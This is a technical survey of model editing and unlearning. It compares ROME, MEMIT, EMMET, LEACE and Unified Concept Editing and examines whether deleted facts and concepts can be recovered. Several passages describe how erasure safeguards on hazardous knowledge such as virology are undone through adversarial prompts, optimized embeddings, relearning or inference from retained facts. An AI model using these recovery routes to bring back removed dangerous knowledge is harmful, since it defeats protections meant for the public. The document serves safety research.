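For fields such as virology, Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved virologists and security professionals use the original.

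## The argument that deletion is not a form of insertion

Fact editors do badly when researchers use them for removal, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit did in the PISCES tests. Perhaps those two editors simply have weaknesses that better engineering could fix. But there is also a general argument that insertion and deletion have different conditions for success:

1. An insertion request names the answer somebody wants. A deletion request names only an answer somebody doesn't want.
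2. An insertion succeeds if one route through the model produces the new answer. A deletion fails if any route to the old answer remains.
3. Most facts can be reached by several routes, including inference from other facts.
4. A concept has no agreed boundary, and it shares its contents with knowledge that the model should keep.

If this is right, a method can meet the conditions for insertion and still fail those for deletion, so success at inserting facts is poor evidence of success at deleting them. The argument doesn't rule out a single algorithm that does both.

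### A request that names no answer

A request to delete the Space Needle's location leaves open what the model should output instead. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with denying a fact. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they might live in several other places, with little reason to prefer one. Deletion is even vaguer than denial, because a denial commits the model to "not Seattle", whereas a model that has lost the fact should have no view on whether the Space Needle is there.

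An insertion also leaves some questions open, because it specifies the model's new answer but not all the consequences of that answer. Suppose an editor tells a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Hase and colleagues point out that the model should then change its estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but that experts could reasonably disagree about the new estimate. A deletion leaves more open, because it doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

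The difference is clearer for an ideal reasoner who works with probabilities. Bayes' rule determines how such a reasoner should take in a new fact s:

P_new(x) = P(x and s) / P(s)

Hase and colleagues used this as a standard for insertion. They trained a transformer from scratch on sentences about people and places, with built-in dependencies such as the one between a person's school and their occupation. They then compared its probabilities after an edit with those of a Bayesian model given the same information. The two consistently differed, but the Bayesian model at least provided a correct answer for comparison.

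Bayes' rule can't simply be run backwards. Suppose one reader gave Seattle a probability of 10% before learning where the tower is, and another gave it 2%. Both now give it 100%, so the current probability doesn't show which earlier one to restore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) states more generally that no plausible operation lowers a probability from 1. Language models are rarely that certain, so in principle someone could divide out the effect of the evidence, but only if they knew how strong it had been.

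The developer can name a replacement, such as "I don't know". That formally makes the request an insertion, but it doesn't block the other routes by which the model can produce "Seattle".

### One route or every route

As it stands, the claim about routes is unfair because it applies a stricter standard to deletion than to insertion. A good insertion also has to generalise. An update that made the model answer "Paris" to every prompt asking where the tower is would also suppress "Seattle", so a perfect update is at least as hard as suppressing "Seattle" alone. Real updates fall well short of that standard, as the missing ripple effects show.

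Partial success is still worth less for a deletion than for an insertion. Suppose an edit works on 95% of phrasings. After an insertion, a user who asks once has a 95% chance of getting the new answer, which may be good enough. After a deletion, somebody can ask in 20 different ways. If each phrasing independently had a 5% chance of revealing the old answer, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real phrasings are not independent, and an attacker who gets "Portland" 19 times and "Seattle" once may not know which to believe. Even so, the worst case matters much more for a deletion than for an insertion.

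Deletion and insertion also differ in the attacks they have to withstand. To be irrecoverable, deleted knowledge must stay out of reach of attackers who retrain the model or read its activations, whereas few people would say an insertion had failed because retraining could reverse it. But Hase and colleagues note that developers may want a model to resist fine-tuning that removes its safety training, in which case an inserted behaviour also has to survive an attack.

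Deletion therefore differs from insertion in degree if the goal is to stop the model from stating a fact. The difference is closer to one of kind if the goal is to make the fact unrecoverable, because an editor can insert "Paris" without removing whatever produces "Seattle".

### Facts that follow from other facts

A deleted fact can sometimes be recovered through other parts of the network, such as the token embeddings, or deduced from facts that nobody asked to delete. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family. A developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still holds that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both facts can work out the deleted one.

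They call a deletion deep if the target k no longer follows from what remains:

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K is the set of facts the model originally held, U is the set it lost, and R is a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child". Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

There is usually more than one way to do this. In the example, removing either supporting fact is enough, provided no other facts imply the target. A set of facts is minimal if removing all of it is enough to delete the target but removing only part of it is not. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half the facts in their dataset. Deleting a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

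The dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one fact at a time, with each of four unlearning methods. They measured recall, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gave the highest score. They also measured accuracy, the share of the other facts that the model kept.

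No method reached 80% on both measures. The best result, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, kept 77% of the other facts once recall had reached 80%. The model lost roughly 160 other facts in trying to delete one, although gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage to the others. Deletion damaged facts about family relationships much more than those about birthplaces or jobs. Even 80% recall is not yet success, because leaving one member of a minimal set in place will often leave a way to derive the target.

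Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied the problem in larger models, using facts about Harry Potter that the models had already learned. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. It queries the model about related characters and also decodes names from the model's intermediate activations, because the answers alone reveal only some of the chains. It then computes a minimum cut, which is a set of facts whose removal breaks every chain found. It chooses the set in which the model's total confidence is lowest.

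Ron and Ginny Weasley can be identified as siblings through their father, Arthur, or their mother, Molly. Removing Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ron breaks both chains, but if the model still contains the fact that Arthur and Molly are married, a third chain runs from Ron to Arthur to Molly to Ginny. Deleting the sibling fact therefore also requires deleting both of Ginny's parent links or both of Ron's, which nobody requested.

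Wang and colleagues compared this with deleting only the targets and with deleting every supporting fact they had found. They used 100 targets and five unlearning methods. These are the results for gradient ascent, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Chains" measures how far the supporting chains were broken or weakened, and "Nearby" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same:

| Facts deleted | Qwen3.5-27B: chains | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby | Gemma4-31B: chains | Gemma4-31B: nearby |
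|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 55.2 | 88.8 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 90.5 |

Gemma's perfect score came from a model so damaged that it also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many of Gemma's chains at least partly intact. Deletion also became harder with more targets. On Qwen, the average chain score across the five methods fell from 99 for 50 targets to 73 for 200. When the researchers trained small adapters instead of all the weights, deleting only the targets sometimes made Qwen more confident of the supporting facts.

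A cut can only break chains that somebody has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Results for one model also don't carry over to another, because models vary a good deal in how well they have learned a given fact, especially for rare entities, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* stresses.

These studies support a weaker claim than the one about "most facts". Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting chains, about 30 each, and family relationships are unusually easy to infer from one another. A phone number can be inferred from almost nothing else, and the same was true of the random birthdays that Deeb and Roger managed to remove. The scores in both studies also depend on whether the supporting facts survive, not on whether the model combines them itself, though this makes little difference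 if an attacker can combine them without the model.

### Dual-use knowledge

The claim about concepts combines two problems, vague boundaries and shared contents. Researchers can settle a vague boundary by choosing where to draw it, as Li and colleagues did when they divided biology into levels of hazard for WMDP. Shared contents are harder to deal with, because the model may be able to rebuild the deleted knowledge from what remains.

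In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain this by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge may be fairly localized, but a capability can emerge from many pieces that are harmless by themselves. For example, a model that has lost every description of a software exploit might reconstruct one from basic programming concepts. This resembles the problem with Ron and Ginny's parents, except that here the developer has explicitly asked to keep the supporting knowledge. If the knowledge to keep is enough to derive the knowledge to delete, no method can fully satisfy the request in a model that reasons well enough.

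Whether knowledge is dangerous also depends on who is using it. A security professional needs the same detailed information about vulnerabilities that an attacker can misuse, and deleting it from the weights takes it away from both. Barez and colleagues add that the deletion might weaken a safeguard, because it could leave the model less able to recognize and avoid similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. They expect developers to need several rounds to specify what to unlearn, much as designers in reinforcement learning have to correct a reward after an agent finds a way to exploit it.

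The paper is mostly an argument and doesn't measure how often models rebuild deleted knowledge. It suggests that a model trained to unlearn dangerous chemistry might develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect, but it offers no experiment showing this. Reconstruction also takes effort and skill. A model that has to work out virology from general biochemistry is probably much less useful to an attacker than one that can recall it, so an imperfect deletion may still be worthwhile. Barez and colleagues themselves consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it usually concerns specific, identifiable data.

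Insertion has vague boundaries too, and it differs from deletion here mainly in how much it matters to go too far. A developer who trains a model on virology texts never has to decide where virology ends, and it hardly matters if the model also learns some immunology, whereas accidentally removing some immunology does matter. This difference doesn't apply to every concept, since the labels that LEACE erases can be as definite as the people assigning them choose to make them.

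### Deletion defined through insertion

In one well-developed theory, deletion really is a kind of insertion. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed what philosophers call the AGM theory, after the authors' initials. It describes how an ideal reasoner should change its beliefs. The reasoner's beliefs form a set K that is logically closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from it. Three operations change the set:

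- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

These correspond roughly to insertion, deletion and update. Two identities, named after the philosophers Isaac Levi and William Harper, connect them. With ¬p for "not p" and ∩ for what two sets have in common, they are:

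Levi identity: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Harper identity: K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p)

The Levi identity defines revision by p as deleting the belief that p is false and then adding p. The Harper identity defines deletion of p as revising by not-p and keeping only the old beliefs that survive. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) states that the two identities make contraction (deletion) and revision interchangeable. If that held for language models, anyone with a good editing method could delete a fact by inserting its negation and comparing the model's beliefs before and after.

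Suppose that a reasoner's beliefs are the following three and everything that follows from them:

- s: the Space Needle is in Seattle.
- s → w: if the Space Needle is in Seattle, it is in Washington State.
- t: the Space Needle was built for a World's Fair.

Together, s and s → w imply w, that the tower is in Washington. To delete w under the Harper identity, the reasoner first revises by ¬w. It can't consistently hold ¬w, s and s → w, so it has to give up either s or s → w. If it trusts its geography more than its memory of the tower, it gives up s. The revised set contains ¬w, s → w and t, and therefore also ¬s.

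The next step keeps only what the original and revised sets have in common. Both contain t and s → w. The revised set lacks w and s, and the original lacks ¬w and ¬s, so all four are dropped. The deletion has removed w and also s, which implied it, as a deep deletion should. The Levi identity reverses this step, since adding ¬w to the contracted set gives the revised set.

The belief w → s, "if the Space Needle is in Washington, it is in Seattle", also survives. The original set contains it because s is true there. The revised set contains it because w is false there, and classical logic counts a conditional with a false first part as true. If the reasoner is later told that the tower is in Washington, it will conclude that the tower is in Seattle.

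This is an instance of the recovery postulate, the most disputed part of the theory:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The recovery postulate requires that deleting a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later says that she did have a child. Under the postulate, the reader should again believe that she had a son and a daughter, though nothing supports either belief.

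Schulte's *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* shows that, under mild assumptions, a contraction can be derived from a revision if and only if it satisfies recovery. Insertion can therefore define exactly those deletions in which restoring the deleted belief brings back everything lost with it. That may be harmless when a scientist is reconsidering a theory, but it would be a serious defect in handling a privacy request. If deleting the state where a woman lives also removed her street address, an attacker could get the address back by guessing the state and telling it to the reasoner. The relearning test checks for a similar weakness in language models.

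Dropping recovery has a drawback too. An alternative called severe withdrawal does without it, but ties unrelated beliefs together. A scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other.

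### What a language model lacks

The usual reply to the AGM objection is that the theory describes a perfect reasoner. Hase and colleagues note that it typically assumes logical omniscience, which is unrealistic even for people. Levi took the belief set to represent what a person is committed to believing, not what they actually believe. Language models often fail to draw even two-step conclusions from facts they hold, so their knowledge is not closed under logical consequence.

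That is a good reason not to apply the AGM theorems directly to models, but closure can't be the whole problem. Logicians also work with belief bases, which are lists of separately held beliefs that needn't include their consequences. Suppose the list is s, s → w and t. Revising it by ¬w and giving up s leaves s → w, t and ¬w. Both lists contain s → w and t, so the Harper identity still gives a sensible deletion. It is arguably a better one, because w → s was never on the list, and adding w back no longer restores Seattle.

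Even this version needs things a model doesn't have, including a list of beliefs to compare. No known operation on two sets of weights keeps exactly the beliefs that both models share. A developer could run the original model beside a copy edited to contradict the fact and output only the answers both give, but the original would still contain the fact.

Negation is another problem. ROME needs an object to write, and "not Seattle" isn't one. If the developer writes "Paris" instead, the original and the edited model both imply that the tower is in Seattle or Paris, which reveals much of what was meant to be deleted. Other formal systems have similar problems. Logic programs have no classical negation, so *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (Binnewies et al., 2017) had to define a substitute. Both identities fail in the logic studied in *Revision of Defeasible Logic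 Preferences* (2012), where new information can cancel earlier conclusions. Much everyday reasoning works like that, and language models learn from everyday reasoning.

A model may not have a single set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that language models simulate the many people who wrote their training text, each with their own beliefs. Training a chatbot to be truthful pushes it towards one consistent view, but nobody knows how far. If the simulator view is even partly right, an edit may change what the model says in one role but not in another. An inserted fact would then generalise poorly, and deleted knowledge could still leak through any role the edit didn't affect.

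Kernel contraction, a method for removing beliefs from a belief base, closely matches deep unlearning. A kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies the target, such as the two facts about Xavier Ross. To delete the target, the reasoner removes at least one belief from every kernel. DUMIC uses a minimum cut to choose which ones. AGM theorists recommend giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and DUMIC uses the model's confidence as a rough substitute for these criteria. Adding a belief to a base is much simpler, because the reasoner doesn't have to choose which beliefs to give up.

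Updating an established fact does involve that choice because, under the Levi identity, an update first deletes the old belief and then adds the new one. ROME and MEMIT mostly skip the deletion.

Logicians have also defined one operation that covers all the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it replacement and writes it K[p/q], meaning that q replaces p. Deletion is the special case where q is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are and so adds nothing. For an ordinary replacement to succeed, the new set must contain q and must not contain p. CounterFact's efficacy score does not test whether p is gone, which is the condition that matters for deletion.

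## One formula for inserting facts and erasing concepts

Insertion and deletion can use the same algorithm even when their conditions for success differ. ROME, MEMIT and LEACE all solve least-squares problems that involve the inverse of a covariance. With the right inputs, and under a few conditions, ROME's formula becomes LEACE's. Researchers have also used a formula closely related to MEMIT's to edit, erase and debias concepts in image generators. In every case, someone first has to choose what the changed matrix should output.

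### ROME and MEMIT solve one problem

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective. Both try to preserve a layer's outputs for old keys while storing new key-value pairs, which ROME stores exactly and MEMIT approximately. Spreading the change over several layers is a separate step that ROME can also use.

To compare the objectives alone, they inserted 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, with both methods editing a single layer. On GPT-J, both scored 92.3 overall. On Llama-2-7B, ROME did better on paraphrases (96.7% against 91.7%) and slightly worse on neighbouring facts (80.8% against 82.8%).

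Their own method, EMMET, stores a whole batch of facts exactly. As before, W is the original matrix, the columns of K₀ are the old keys, C is K₀K₀ᵀ, and the columns of K and V are the new keys and values. EMMET solves

minimize ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² subject to ŴK = V

The derivation follows ROME's, with one vector of Lagrange multipliers for each fact, and gives the update

Δ = (V − WK)(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For a single fact, KᵀC⁻¹K is a number and the update is the same as ROME's. For a batch, it is a matrix that measures how much the new keys overlap. This matrix has an inverse only if no new key is a combination of the others. Gupta and colleagues found that the inverse was often numerically unstable, so they added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of KᵀC⁻¹K.

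EMMET performed almost identically to MEMIT on three models, in batches of up to 10,000 facts. The researchers had hoped that storing facts exactly would do less damage to a model's other abilities, but both methods reduced performance on four ordinary language tasks to a similar degree. They suggest that exactness doesn't help because the key is only an average over random prefixes, and that editors with this objective may be near their limit.

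There is a simpler explanation for the similarity. Writing R for V − WK, a standard matrix identity turns MEMIT's update into

RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K + I)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Both methods are therefore cases of one formula:

Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K + αI)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

Setting α to 0 stores the facts exactly, and setting it to 1 gives MEMIT. The EMMET experiments used 0.1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the new key's output moves 100% of the way to its target when α is 0, 93% when α is 0.1 and 56% when α is 1.

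EMMET with α = 0.1 is also exactly MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on old facts. This fits the paper's finding that EMMET needed a larger weight on old facts to reach the same peak performance as MEMIT. The batch experiments therefore compared two relaxed constraints and can't show the effect of exact storage. The comparison of single edits is better evidence, and exactness made only a modest difference there.

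### LEACE as an edit to the identity matrix

Gupta and colleagues don't discuss concept erasure, but their formula also yields LEACE. Let X be an activation with its mean subtracted, and let K now be the cross-covariance matrix, with one column for each class of the label. LEACE looks for the matrix T that changes the activations least while removing their covariance with the label:

minimize E‖TX − X‖² subject to TK = 0

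This is EMMET's problem with different inputs:

| Part of the problem | ROME and EMMET | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting matrix | The second matrix of an MLP layer | The identity |
| Outputs to preserve | Those for a sample of old keys | The activations themselves |
| New keys | One for each edited subject | The covariances between activation and label |
| New values | Vectors that make the new objects likely | Zero |

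Putting W = I and V = 0 into the batch formula gives

T = I − K(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

The usual form of LEACE's matrix is I − A⁻¹PA, where A whitens the activations and P projects onto the columns of AK. When C is invertible, A is C^(−1/2) and the projection is

P = AK(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA

Multiplying by A⁻¹ on the left and A on the right, and using A² = C⁻¹, gives the same T.

The match depends on three conditions. One is that C is invertible, which means that the activations vary in every direction. When they don't, *LEACE* uses a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

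The two formulas match only if they also treat the mean in the same way. ROME uses the uncentred covariance of its keys, whereas LEACE subtracts the mean activation μ before computing the covariance and adds the constant (I − T)μ after applying T, which keeps the average activation unchanged.

The last condition concerns the number of classes. Each input belongs to exactly one class, so the columns of K add up to zero and KᵀC⁻¹K has no ordinary inverse. A pseudoinverse solves this too, and so does dropping redundant columns. If the label has two classes, one key then remains and the formula is the same as ROME's.

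The earlier example, with C = diag(4, 1) and k = (1, 1), confirms this. When the value is zero, only the direction of k matters.

- In ROME's formula, C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. The gap between the new and old outputs is (−1, −1), so Λ = (−0.8, −0.8). Adding Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to the identity gives a matrix with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.2, 0.2).
- In LEACE's, A = diag(0.5, 1) and Ak = (0.5, 1). The projection P has the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), so A⁻¹PA has the rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). Subtracting this from the identity gives the same matrix.

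The result sends (1, 1) to zero, as it should.

Exactness matters far more for erasing concepts than for inserting facts. With α = 1, the formula would only shrink (1, 1) to 44% of its length. For any α above zero, T is invertible, so a new linear classifier could undo the change and predict the label as well as before. So MEMIT's relaxed constraint, which stores facts about as well as the exact one, would not erase the concept at all.

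### Folding the eraser into the next layer

Suppose that the next step in the model multiplies the erased activation by a weight matrix M. The result is

M(Tx + (I − T)μ) = MTx + M(I − T)μ

The model can skip the eraser if its developer replaces M with MT and adds the constant M(I − T)μ to the layer's bias. Written out, the new matrix is

MT = M − MK(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

This is EMMET's formula again, with M as the starting matrix and zero as the value. Erasing a label from activations is therefore equivalent to editing the weights that multiply them. *LEACE* proves that its eraser makes the smallest change under many measures of distance. One of these is the distance after multiplying by M, so the folded edit also changes the layer's output as little as possible.

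In its language model experiments, *LEACE* erases part-of-speech information immediately after the normalization step before each layer, where the next operation is a matrix multiplication. Folding the erasure into the weights should therefore work there, but every matrix that multiplies the activation needs the edit, including three in a standard attention layer. The hidden state also bypasses these matrices, so the part-of-speech information still reaches later layers, which need their own edits.

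Folding weakens the distinction between changing weights and changing activations. *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, extends this idea by describing fine-tuning, small trained adapters and interventions on activations all as weight updates that depend on a control signal.

### Why the same formula does different jobs

ROME's key is an activation the model computes from the text "Space Needle". LEACE's key for a two-class label is a multiple of the difference between two average activations, and there may be no text that produces it. ROME aims to change the output for one key, so any effect on other keys that overlap with it is damage, whereas LEACE is supposed to change every activation with a component in the direction it removes.

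Zero also means something different in each case. LEACE maps the cross-covariance to zero, which is exactly what linear guardedness requires. If ROME wrote a zero value for the Space Needle, the edited layer would add nothing at the end of the tower's name. Other layers could still supply "Seattle", and anything the edited layer had supplied about the tower's height and architect would also be lost.

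A model trained without the tower's location would probably still recognize the tower as a building and produce a value that reflects this, so zero doesn't represent ignorance either. That value would be a better target for deletion, but finding it would require retraining the model without that fact.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers that read one set of activations, so it doesn't carry over to facts. Even if an edit satisfied ŴK = 0 exactly, the model could still produce the fact through other layers or by inference.

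### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) handles several kinds of editing request with a single equation. It works with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A language model first turns the prompt into vectors called text embeddings. Cross-attention layers then use two matrices to turn each embedding into information that guides the image.

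Let c be the embedding of a concept's name and W one of those matrices. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) takes a set E of concepts to edit, each with a target output v*, and a set P of concepts to preserve. It minimizes

Σ_E ‖Ŵc − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖Ŵc − Wc‖²

which has the solution

Ŵ = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P Wccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's solution in different notation, with text embeddings as keys and a chosen list of concepts in place of the Wikipedia sample. If the list contains only the coordinate directions, the formula reduces to TIME's, an earlier editing method for image models that protects all directions equally. UCE can instead protect the concepts closest to the target.

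The kind of edit depends only on the target:

- To erase an artist's style, v* is the old output for a broader word, such as "art".
- To moderate a concept such as nudity, v* is the old output for an empty prompt.
- To debias a profession, v* is the old output for its name plus adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female".

UCE therefore erases a concept by updating its meaning to that of a chosen replacement. For example, after the edit, "Van Gogh" means roughly what "art" meant before.

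Debiasing takes several rounds. In each round, the algorithm generates test images, uses the image classifier CLIP to estimate the proportions, and adjusts the amounts. Once a profession is close enough to the desired proportions, the algorithm adds it to the preserved set so that later edits don't disturb it.

Cross-attention suits this method because it connects the words to the image. The text embeddings stay the same at every step of image generation, so one edit applies throughout. UCE therefore needs only the concept's name and doesn't have to average over prefixes as ROME does, and an edit takes less than a minute.

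In tests on ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the requested object in 78.2% of the images before erasure, 2.6% after erasure with UCE, and 12.6% after erasure with ESD-u, a fine-tuning method. Accuracy on the other objects rose slightly with UCE, from 78.2% to 79.8%, but fell to 63.2% with ESD-u.

UCE could also erase 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but quality collapsed at 500, even though the researchers had put 500 other artists in the preserved set. They suggest that a model needs to retain some minimum number of artists to keep its general ability to generate images.

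For 35 professions, they measured how far the share of each gender was from one half, on a scale from 0 (perfect balance) to 1 (every image shows the same gender). The edits lowered the average from 0.67 to 0.22. CLIP both guided the edits and scored the results, so its errors could make the improvement look larger than it was.

A single edit that combined erasure, debiasing and moderation reached 0.27. It reduced the number of images classified as nude by 58%, compared with 49% for an edit that moderated nudity alone.

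The edits do not cover biases that come from combinations of words. For example, 50% of the images for "person" showed men, compared with 88% for "successful person".

### Whether the erased images are gone

Making a name point to something else need not remove the ability to draw what it used to mean. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested this for ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. Two of their co-authors, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had also worked on UCE. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the requested concept:

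| Test | UCE | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for the erased concept | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 6.5 |
| Embedding optimized to bring the concept back | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| Completing an image begun by the original model | 62.1 | 3.2 |
| Prompt for an unrelated concept | 75.0 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE mostly steers the model away from a concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to destroying it but does more damage to unrelated concepts. UCE's formula helps explain this, because it changes the output for the embedding of "Van Gogh", but a different embedding may still produce the original output.

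UCE's two highest scores for an erased concept came from tests that can themselves supply information about the concept. One test does this by optimizing an embedding. That isn't always enough to bring a concept back, since gradient ascent scored only 0.6%, but that model had also become worse at drawing in general. In the other, the completion test, the original model had carried out 10 of the 50 steps, so the image may already have contained an outline of the concept. When the original model had carried out only five steps, UCE scored 42.7%, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model.

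UCE can also disturb the concepts it is meant to preserve, because least squares only minimizes the total error. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the more a preserved embedding overlaps with the erased one, the more its output must change, with overlap measured using the same inverse weighting as in ROME. The paper's method restricts the edit to directions in which no preserved embedding has a component, much as AlphaEdit does for facts.

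On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still found the erased object in 7.8% of images after UCE and in 0.8% after the new method. Most of UCE's failures involved golf balls, which still appeared in 56% of images. Accuracy on other objects fell by 6.7 points with UCE and 2.4 with the new method. The new method should not have reduced accuracy at all, but the model adds word-position information to the embeddings, which the edit does not account for.

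According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works in any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. For FLUX, a newer generator, Zhang and colleagues changed the embedding layers instead. The erased object still appeared in 23.9% of images after UCE, compared with 1.0% after their own method. Both figures come from ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether an optimized embedding could bring the objects back.

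### Comparing methods by the neurons they change

Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, look for common ground in the neurons that different methods affect. They consider ROME and MEMIT insufficient for concepts, for much the same reason as the PISCES paper. Instead, they compare four other methods:

- neuron editing, which amplifies a few neurons that Dai and colleagues' attribution method selects;
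- fine-tuning of one MLP matrix;
- sparse autoencoders, which strengthen one feature in the hidden state;
- steering vectors, which add the average difference between texts with and without the concept to the hidden state.

All four methods add something to the hidden state. For the two that change it directly, the researchers used the pseudoinverse of the second MLP matrix to calculate which changes in neuron activity would have the same effect. They then compared the neurons with the largest relative changes.

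In a late layer of Llama-3-8B, the neurons most changed by sparse autoencoders and by steering vectors overlapped by 66%. The overlap between neuron editing and fine-tuning was 6%, although the paper's abstract describes both overlaps as high. The 66% may be partly due to the calculation, which divides each change by the neuron's original activity, so neurons that were almost inactive can rank highly for either method. Repeating the calculation with random changes to the hidden state would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

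Han and colleagues strengthened six emotions in their experiments and did not try to erase any. In the same layer, sparse autoencoders succeeded on 73% of the test texts, steering vectors on 62%, neuron editing on 47% and fine-tuning on 36%. When they amplified the neurons for anger, the model stopped using the word "happy" but still described someone who felt great after breakfast. When they strengthened the autoencoder's feature for anger, the model described that person as frustrated.

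Steering strengthens a concept by adding to the activations the average difference between activations on texts with and without the concept. For a two-class label, this steering vector is a multiple of LEACE's key, and LEACE maps it to zero. Once a developer has folded LEACE into a weight matrix, adding the steering vector to that matrix's input no longer changes its output.

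## Deleting a fact by editing in a refusal

Unified Concept Editing erases an artist's style by making the artist's name mean something else. A knowledge editor could similarly delete a fact from a language model by replacing the old answer with "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Editing as Unlearning* and conclude that unlearning researchers should compare their methods with the best knowledge editors. If they are right, deletion is an update whose new answer is a refusal, and existing editors can already do it.

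### From "not the old answer" to "I don't know"

Let f₀ be the original model and f the changed one. For a question x, let y be the current answer and y* the new answer that an editor wants. Li and colleagues define the tasks by what f should output:

| Task | Questions in the request | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | f(x) = y* | f(x) = f₀(x) |
| Unlearning | f(x) ≠ y | f(x) = f₀(x) |
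| Editing as unlearning | f(x) = ∅ | f(x) = f₀(x) |

Here ∅ stands for a sentence that expresses ignorance, such as "I don't know". That answer is not "Seattle", so any model that satisfies the last row also satisfies the unlearning row. The reverse is false, because answering "Portland" or gibberish would also satisfy f(x) ≠ y.

Li and colleagues single out refusal by adding the premise that, after unlearning a fact, a model should treat it as the original model treats material it has never seen. Developers usually train assistants to admit ignorance in that situation. This premise is close to the standard of equivalence, whereas the unlearning row by itself requires only that the model not state the fact.

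Another problem with applying the definitions to deletion is that, taken literally, they require the model to keep answering "Seattle" to a rephrased question, because the rephrasing is not in the request. Li and colleagues evidently don't intend this, since they test rephrasings and count the old answer as a failure.

### Forty facts from pretraining

Their main experiment used 217 questions from the TOFU benchmark about real authors and world facts. They tried to delete the answers to 40 of them from Llama2-7B and used others to check what the model kept. The score is the share of words in the true answer that also appear in the model's answer. It was 0.82 before any deletion.

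| Method | Forget set | Forget set, rephrased | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. AlphaEdit, which changes the weights only along directions in which old keys have almost no component, had the best balance between forgetting and preserving other knowledge. WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory, preserved more but forgot less.

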